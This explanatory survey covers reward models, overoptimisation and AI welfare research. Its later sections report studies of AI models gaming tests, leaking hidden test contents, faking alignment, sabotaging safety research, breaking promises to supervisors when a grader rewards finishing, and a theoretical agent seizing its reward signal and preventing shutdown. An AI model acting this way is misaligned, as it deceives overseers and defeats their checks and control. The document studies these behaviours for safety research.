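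A prompt can reverse the vector's ratings. When Gemma played its usual helpful assistant, harmless tasks rated 4.52 points above harmful ones, but when a prompt told it to play an evil character, harmful tasks rated 1.15 points higher. In a separate network that encoded only the text, the evil prompt shrank the preference for harmless tasks but did not reverse it. So the vector seems to reflect what the current character favours and not just what the tasks are about. But it predicted the evil character's choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24, and it also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference.

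Emotions affect these choices too. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a vector for that emotion. They then asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and rated the activities from these choices, as chess players are rated from their games. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

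Activities tended to have high ratings if they activated the "blissful" vector and low ratings if they activated the "hostile" vector. Adding the blissful vector while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303. The vectors also respond to events. For example, the "panicked" vector became active when the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20.

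Sofroniew and colleagues found much the same emotion vectors before the model had any training as an assistant, so it probably learned them from human writing. The vectors represent the emotions of the user and of fictional characters in the same way as the model's own. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. But the model can use earlier text, so it may not need a lasting mood to behave consistently.

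### A direction for things going well

In *How's it going* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov tested what reward itself does to a language model, using mazes built out of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. They rewarded models for reaching a set square emoji, punished them for reaching a card index, and treated a receipt as neutral. After training, they extracted one vector from moves that led to reward and another from moves that led to punishment.

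The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, and they also changed models' behaviour well outside the maze. Adding the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers, refuse requests and keep going back over their work. The reward vector had the opposite effects, and was more active when a model answered maths and general knowledge questions correctly. Swapping which emoji brought reward gave the same results, so the effects didn't depend on the meanings of the two emoji, a card index and a set square.

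Han and colleagues interpret this as a "functional welfare axis", a representation of how well things are going for the model's goals. It is a better candidate for liking than the preference vector because it responds to how things are going, not only to what the model might do next. However, Han doubts that the trained models liked the rewarded emoji outside the maze, but the team didn't test this rigorously.

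Reward didn't create the axis. The vectors had the same effects in models that had never been trained on the maze, including models trained only to predict text. The team's conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, reports that the effects also largely persist when models learn the maze from examples instead of rewards. So a network that doesn't receive its reward as an input can still represent some outcomes as good and others as bad, but it may do so by drawing on what it learned from human writing.

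The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that several separate measures of "functional wellbeing" agree more closely in larger models. It also identifies a zero point between good and bad experiences, and reports that models tried to end the bad ones when they could. If the zero point holds up, it would partly answer Thomas's worry, because it is based on what models do rather than on the size of a number. The researchers also created inputs called "euphorics" to raise functional wellbeing. If the measure is supposed to track how well things are going for a model, euphorics might mislead it as a sweetener misleads the tongue, since they arrive through the normal input rather than through a change to the network.

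### From function to feeling

The researchers acknowledge that none of these experiments shows that a language model feels anything. A model's reports of distress are especially weak evidence because it learned to write from text in which people describe their feelings. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* cites a finding that Gemma 3 acts more and more distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers. A person might write the same things in that situation, so a model that imitates people well would too. A rat's gape is better evidence because the rat didn't learn it from descriptions of disgust.

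*The talker-feeler gap* objects more generally that a program can pursue a goal very effectively without feeling anything, so any feeling it did have might play no part in what it does. Nobody could then tell whether a request made it feel good or bad. This conclusion holds only if feelings play no role in the computation. Under Butlin's conditions, a state feels bad partly because it makes the system avoid something, so a conscious state with that role could not be pleasant.

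Researchers could more easily test whether wanting and liking can separate inside a language model. They could use the preference vector to make a model choose a task it normally avoids, then measure its value on the functional welfare axis while it does the task. If that value stayed low but the model kept choosing the task, the model would resemble the rats that kept returning to the shock rod.

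## Can a learned reward model be driven up by something people did not want?

A programmer can write a rule that rewards a language model for reaching a certain emoji in a maze, but not one that rewards it for giving helpful or tactful answers. Developers instead ask people to choose between answers, train a reward model to predict the choices, and use its score as the reward signal. The score can then rise for reasons unrelated to what people wanted.

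### From choices to scores

A labeller reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered so that it outputs a single number for each answer, its score r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

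The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the prediction is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the prediction is 95%.

Suppose a labeller picks A, but the untrained model gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, which means the labeller's choice has a probability of only 27%. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability (1.31 here), so the algorithm changes the network to raise r(A) and lower r(B). If the scores become 2 and 0, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Over many thousands of pairs, the network learns which features tend to go with being chosen, and can then score answers that nobody has compared.

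Reinforcement training then makes the policy's high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the algorithm also penalizes the policy for drifting from a copy of the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. If a policy becomes certain to give an answer it used to give 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original model is log 100, or about 4.6.

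A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to the same question, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

### Where the score can go wrong

People don't always choose what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The people judging it wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but they chose behavior that only looked like grasping. A reward model could predict such choices perfectly and still reward the policy for behavior people did not want.

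A reward model's scores can also fail to match people's choices. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing such answers, and training collapsed.

A reward model that matches people's choices on familiar answers may not match them on new ones. Policy training makes this more likely because it changes which answers the reward model scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because policy training concentrates on answers that the model scores far too high.

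### What selection does to errors

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer that scores u then has an expected quality of u/2, because quality and error have the same distribution and so account for equal shares of the score on average. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for bell curves with mean 0, in which quality's expected share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error's variance is 3 and quality's is still 1, the expected quality is only u/4.

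An answer picked at random has an expected error of 0, but half of the top-scoring answer's lead is probably due to luck. The table's second and third columns show the effect of choosing the top-scoring answer from larger sets. The last column adds another source of error, a bonus of 10 points given to one answer in 1,000 regardless of quality.

| Answers to choose from | Expected top score, no bonus | Expected quality, no bonus | Expected quality, rare bonus |
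|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

With only ordinary independent noise and no bonus, the score increasingly exaggerates the quality of the chosen answer as the set of answers grows, but quality keeps rising. With the bonus, quality rises at first and then falls. A set of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one with the bonus, and an answer with the bonus is chosen even if it is bad. A developer who checked 500 answers would have a 61% chance of missing the bonus.

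Quality recovers slightly at 10,000 because about ten answers now have the bonus, and the best of them usually gets the highest reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than under a bell curve, quality may not recover, because a larger set of answers keeps producing larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with a KL penalty. With light-tailed error, relaxing the penalty can make the best policy as useful as you like. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the heavy-tailed result is mainly a warning about future sources of reward.

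The error's tail must also be heavier than quality's. If both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, with a finite mean, the symmetry argument still applies and the expected quality is still u/2.

Quality can also fall if the reward model's error grows with something the policy learns to do more of. Suppose that adding x pages to an answer changes its quality by 2x − x², because some detail helps but too much is tedious. A reward model that has seen only short answers might learn a score of about 2x. Quality peaks at one added page, where the gain is 1 and the score is 2. With two added pages, the gain is back to 0 but the score has risen to 4.

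### Over-optimisation

Researchers call it over-optimisation when further training raises a reward model's score but lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models and used the gold model to measure their quality.

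The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it closely followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for a given reward model:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Independent noise alone could not explain the fall in the score, so Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

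Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. A larger policy reached its peak at about the same distance as a smaller one. The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not detect any difference between what people choose and what they want.

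The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes, including in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less each time. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar. They calculated that the benefit of splitting training into k rounds grows with log k, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

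Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. They trained smaller models on M comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each smaller model, they increased n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true quality reached. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that more data brings rapidly diminishing returns.

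They also proved an upper limit on the gain, in standard deviations of true quality:

gain ≤ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developers allow, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow 5.4, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. Letting the policy drift much further than log(pM) can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The proof assumes that quality follows a bell curve, and the experiments again used a model in place of people.

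### The highest-scoring words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied what drives reward model scores up and down. They had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of text that the model treats as a unit, and each model had between 128,000 and 256,000 of them.

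One small model, based on Google's Gemma, gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". Another, from the same developer but based on Meta's Llama, scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of computer code. But "blacks" was also near the bottom of the Gemma model's list, and "homosexuals" was near the bottom of the Llama model's. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words had appeared mostly in answers that labellers rejected as harmful, so the models may have learned to penalise the words themselves.

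The researchers compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that 12,515 website visitors had made between pairs of things, people and ideas. The models agreed with the visitors at 0.29 on average and with each other at 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The visitors ranked "Universe" first and "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked them 320th on average and 6,591st. Some of the disagreement may reflect the different task, since the visitors saw pictures and chose for themselves which of two things to rank higher. The visitors were also volunteers, not a representative sample.

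Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers that would score as high as possible. The Gemma model gave "LOVE" a score of about 4.6, but gave 9.0 to the same word between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold type. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts from this difference that 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. When the search could use more tokens and the question no longer asked for one word, the search produced ungrammatical mixtures of praise, formatting and greetings. Christian and colleagues call these "superstimuli", after the images used to study what computer vision networks respond to. They also resemble the banded rod that gull chicks pecked more than a lifelike head.

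### Length, flattery and format

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied more ordinary answers, since people rarely read one-word ones. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

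Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed more than half the time. Both the reward models and people strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. On flattery, the reward models favoured the exaggerated version about as often as people did, but the general language models chose the flattering answer 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

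Some of these biases probably began in the labellers' choices. In a sample of the reward models' training data, labellers chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the equivalent case. A slight preference like this can arise without labellers valuing jargon itself, perhaps because experts use more technical terms and also give better answers. A reward model that learns to reward the jargon will then give high scores to answers that have only the jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated answers as worse, its disagreement with people fell only slightly, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

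Researchers can test only for biases that somebody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to propose explanations for why one answer scored higher than another. It tested each explanation by adding the named feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For the three reward models studied, the best explainers' proposals passed both tests 41–48% of the time. This beat a general language model, but most explanations still failed at least one test, so developers don't yet have a reliable way to list what a reward model rewards.

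### Empty answers that AI judges accept

In some training, a language model acts as a judge: it compares each answer with a correct one and replies yes or no, and a yes earns a reward of 1. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that a policy's answers had shrunk to only a few words, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and that the judge kept marking them correct.

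They tried ten such empty answers on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" as correct 73% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 28.9% of the time. Llama accepted a single colon 77.2% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted the empty answers to these questions less than 1% of the time on average, but o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another set. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) had already shown that one fixed, irrelevant answer could achieve an 86.5% win rate on a popular test that used an AI judge.

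Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding 20,000 examples to a judge's training data, each consisting of only the opening sentence of an answer and labelled as wrong. The retrained judges almost never accepted the empty answers, even though these were not among the new examples. The smaller judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. This result is more encouraging than the one for jargon and vagueness, probably because an empty answer is always wrong, while a technical term is sometimes useful.

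### Values left over from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model trained on a huge amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated the difference between "love" and "freedom" further, using 54 versions of the question and standard psychological word lists. Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those based on Gemma gave relatively high ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The original language models differed in the same way before anyone trained them on preferences.

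These reward models could have differed for other reasons, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from both bases, using the same settings and preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of it. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that much training. The gap between another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained large after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

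### What benchmarks measure

Researchers test reward models on answers whose quality they already know. In *RewardBench 2*, a reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best averaged 84.1% across six areas, but only 66.3% when judging whether an answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". One area checks for arbitrary preferences by asking questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

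More recent tests cover harder tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists benchmarks for long documents, images and individual users' preferences. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether AI judges can tell if an agent has completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 89.7%, just under the 90% that developers commonly want before they use a judge for training. The weakest models scored about twenty points lower.

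A reward model that scores well on a benchmark can still train a policy poorly. Malik and colleagues found that results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with how well they worked in practice. The correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Both are weak, but they are higher than the near-zero correlations for two alternative tests.

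Average scores can also hide biases that cancel out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models. Leading ones tended to score stereotypes about race and religion below their opposites, but stereotypes about gender and occupation above them, so their overall bias could look close to zero. Models with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37). The wording of a test also affects scores. One model picked the morally acceptable action in 39.4% of pairs under one prompt and 99.6% under another, so a low score may be due more to the test than to the model.

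### Does the score misrepresent anything?

A programmer's reward for reaching an emoji can't be wrong about how much reward the agent gets, because it sets that amount, as a final bid sets a painting's price. A reward model is more like a valuer's estimate before the sale, which can be wrong. Developers train the model to match people's choices, and theories that base content on function can use this training history as a standard of correctness. The training algorithm that uses the scores also succeeds only if people prefer the higher-scoring answers.

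The difference between two scores is a prediction about what people prefer, so it can be true or false. If the scores predicted that 99% of people would prefer "LOVE" in asterisks, but people were evenly split when asked, the scores would be false. A single score, such as the 4.6 for "LOVE", can't be true or false on its own, because you could add 100 to every score without changing any prediction.

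The answer depends on which people you ask. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A perfectly trained reward model will score a short answer about 0.41 higher than a long one, because the logistic function σ(0.41) is about 0.6. These scores correctly represent the group's preferences, but they rank the answers in the wrong order for 40% of its members.

Sometimes no set of scores can correctly represent even the group's preferences. Suppose three labellers rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, and two prefer B to C, so scores that match these preferences must also put A above C. But two of the three prefer C to A. The formula assumes that a group's preferences can be placed on a single scale, and when they can't, the scores must misrepresent some of them however much data the developers collect.

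It is less clear whether the score represents what people choose or what they want. If labellers choose a flattering answer over a more useful one, a reward model that scores the flattery higher correctly predicts their choice but misrepresents which answer would help them more. Dretske's bacteria raised a similar problem, since their magnets could indicate either north or oxygen-free mud. The training formula contains only choices, which favours the view that the score represents choices. But developers often give labellers written guidelines, and if labellers are told to choose the most accurate answer, it is reasonable to say that the reward model's function includes tracking accuracy.

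Labellers probably never judged whether a fragment of computer code or the word "homosexuals" was a better answer to what the greatest thing ever is. One could argue that the reward model has no function on such unfamiliar inputs, so its scores for them are meaningless, like a thermometer's reading beyond the end of its scale. That is plausible for strings that only a researcher's search would find, but less so for the answers a policy produces in training, because developers build reward models to score answers that nobody has compared.

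The AI judges avoid most of these problems. They are instructed to check whether an answer matches a correct one. A colon doesn't match, so a "yes" is wrong whoever the labellers were. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma are also informative, because Christian and colleagues trained them on the same people's choices. If one predicts that most of those people would choose "freedom" over "love" and the other predicts the opposite, at least one is wrong, even if those people are never asked.

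## Do trained agents pursue the reward signal, its intended object or something else?

Even an accurate reward signal doesn't determine what an agent will learn to pursue. Suppose programmers train a cleaning robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot might come to want a clean room, or to want the button pressed, or it might get into the habit of carrying small objects to bins. As long as the programmers press the button at the right moments, the robot earns the same reward in all three cases.

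### The case that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents.

His reason is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When the robot drops a can in the bin, it has been processing information about cans and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to act on that information. If the robot later discovers that the button causes reward, it still has no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. It might even have a motive not to press it, since a robot that cares about clean rooms could foresee that pressing the button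 would make it care about buttons.

Turner argues that training agents by selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Natural selection favoured animals that spread their genes, yet people don't mainly aim to spread theirs. Selecting for reward also equally favours agents that pursue something that always comes with it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours a robot that carries rubbish to red objects just as much as one that seeks reward.

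Some mathematical proofs show that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the highest reward if the agent explores enough to discover everything that is rewarding. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would end up taking cocaine, but most people never try it.

Turner was writing about methods that adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Programs that search for the action with the highest predicted reward are an obvious candidate.

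Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent would learn what reward is only after it had acquired other goals. But a language model learns about reward from text before its reinforcement training begins, so reinforcement could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward a model's main goal.

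### The case that a capable agent would seize the signal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a very different conclusion about an idealised agent that uses its observations to work out what its goal is. Michael Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

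The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit its past rewards perfectly, because the two numbers have always been the same. To find out which is right, the agent could hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.7. It should receive 0.7 if the reward is the number on the box, or 1 if it is the number the camera sees. When it tries this, it receives 1, so its best plan is now to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

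The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out far more confident in the box explanation than in the camera explanation.
4. Testing costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
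5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can defeat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the agent's initial confidence and on how far ahead it plans. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.7 per step, the test costs one step's reward, and the card would earn 1 per step afterwards. If the agent gives the camera explanation a probability p and has n steps left after the test, the test is worthwhile when

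0.3pn > 0.7

The agent needs only five more steps to justify the test if p is 0.5, but more than 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Cohen thinks a chess program is like the second case, because the idea that winning brings reward is much simpler than the idea that the program runs on a computer on Earth, where something could intercept its reward. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would not run the test either.

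The agent must also avoid being stopped. If people notice the card after two steps and switch the agent off, it gets a total reward of 2, whereas 100 steps of ordinary work would have given it 70. Cohen therefore doubts that an agent would openly seize its reward if it could not prevent people from shutting it down. If he is right, good behaviour in weaker agents is weak evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

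In the interview, Cohen also replies to Turner that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games must learn what counts as success in each one from something it observes, such as the score. The agent may be able to interfere with whatever it observes. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could become much better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

The first point is convincing for agents that must learn new goals as they work. But an agent can use a score as evidence about its goal without making the score its goal. A cook who watches a guest's face to see whether the soup is good usually wants more than a smile. Cohen and colleagues would answer that the agent's rewards fit "make them smile" as well as "make good soup", and that no later observation could rule out "make them smile". The disagreement therefore depends largely on the third assumption.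 The cook already has other reasons to care about soup, and Turner expects training to make an agent care about ordinary objects in a similar way before it considers the signal.

### Plans judged by learned value

Steve Byrnes, who studies how an AI built like a human brain might behave, takes a position between these two. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he considers agents that plan ahead using a learned model of the world. Such an agent can't use its reward function to evaluate a plan it has not carried out, so it has to judge the plan by its current desires, which are the values it has learned so far.

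Byrnes describes this agent as a planner plus a "demon", a simple process that edits the planner's desires whenever a reward differs from what they predicted. Over time, the edits make the desires match the rewards more closely, so the whole system tends towards more reward. But the planner pursues whatever it desires at the time, which may not be reward.

The planner could come to desire reward itself if it had a concept of reward and the demon made that concept attractive. Byrnes gives two main reasons why this may not happen. One is that if the demon mostly makes attractive whatever came just before an unexpected reward, the reward itself comes too late to become attractive this way.

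The other reason, which he calls "finders keepers", is a form of the blocking seen in rats. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1. Years later, the child learns that eating sweets also causes a signal in the brain. The sweets already predict the whole reward, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, and the idea of the brain signal doesn't become attractive. This protection would fail if a drug kept the error from ever reaching zero, as in Redish's model of addiction.

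Byrnes concludes that nearly everyone has a weak drive towards reward, since people like to feel good, but that almost nobody cares only about reward. In *Reward Function Design*, he points out that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward systems would respond strongly to the drugs, but they decide against taking them because of their learned values. Some people with alcoholism even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their rewards to fit their values.

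That is good for the person, but a programmer might be alarmed to find an agent editing its reward function to protect its own goals. Byrnes also warns of the opposite problem: after enough training, an agent's desires may fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits every mistake in it. And if people can punish only the lies they detect, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught. The agent may then learn to lie more carefully, and so pursue neither what its designers wanted nor the reward signal itself.

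### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite this as a famous case of a model doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

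If the coin is at the right-hand end of all 1,000 training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right would both collect 1,000 rewards. If the coin were elsewhere in 20 of those levels, the agent that runs right might collect only 980. Without such levels, the rewards favour neither goal, and an agent may learn whichever is easier.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something that only happened to coincide with reward in training. The reward signal was correct, since it rose exactly when the agent reached the coin. With saccharin, by contrast, the signal responds to the wrong substance.

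The agent resembles an addicted person who still craves a drug that no longer gives much pleasure, because both pursue something that is no longer rewarding. The likeness is limited, though, because the person's wanting has separated from liking, and nothing in this agent clearly corresponds to liking. The agent may also never have wanted the coin.

The causes also differ. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, a sensitized dopamine system produces the person's wanting. The agent runs right because its training levels left the goal ambiguous, and more training with the coin in other places would probably correct this behavior.

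### Language models that cheat

Developers often reward a language model when its program passes a set of automatic tests. The model can earn this reward by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests. AISI, an institute that tests AI models for the UK government, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 before its release. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) reports that the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating among the public models METR had run with the same software. The true rate could be higher, since METR can count only the cheating it detects.

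We can't tell why a model cheats from how often it cheats. A model that marks every difficult test as "skip" may have learned a narrow trick that worked in training, without any representation of reward. Turner distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a task, as this model does, from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Most of what people call reward hacking in language models could be the former.

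In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage safety research. A narrow coding trick would not explain this, and neither would a simple desire for reward, since most of the new behaviour earned no reward.

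The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts described cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and earned reward for it, but it didn't become more malicious in general. This supports Turner's claim that the effect of a reward depends on what it strengthens. Rewarding cheating may strengthen a general willingness to do forbidden things, but perhaps only if the model takes cheating to be forbidden.

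### Can a model learn to please its grader?

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue high scores. They first trained it on documents about supposed biases in reward models, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited other biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Separate habits could not easily explain this, because habits form through past reward. The model had apparently learned a more general goal, such as doing whatever reward models score highly. Because the researchers had trained it to do this, the experiment shows that a model can acquire such a goal but doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

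Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the same tendency in models that nobody had designed to have it. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what its grader rewards change its behaviour. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a set of tests or a reward model.

It is hard to measure what a trained agent pursues because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. Researchers could tell the model that the grader and the developers disagree, but models often treat this as a trap. In one case, a model wrote that it should follow the user's preference because graders would reward that.

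Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a model learned that its grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses more double quotation marks than the second, the grader's supposed preference has more influence than the leadership's. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

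The researchers needed the second party because, in their early experiments, a model that learned only one party's preference often attributed the same preference to everyone else. A model whose goal was to please users might therefore have followed the grader's preference as if it were the users' own.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. That makes it less likely that the shift toward the grader happened simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

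The results on honesty were more worrying. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while the leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
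|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded finishing as it had before reading any of the documents. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. The results were similar in a second task, in which models could falsify reports. A developer who tested the late version only while it expected honesty to score well would greatly overestimate its honesty.

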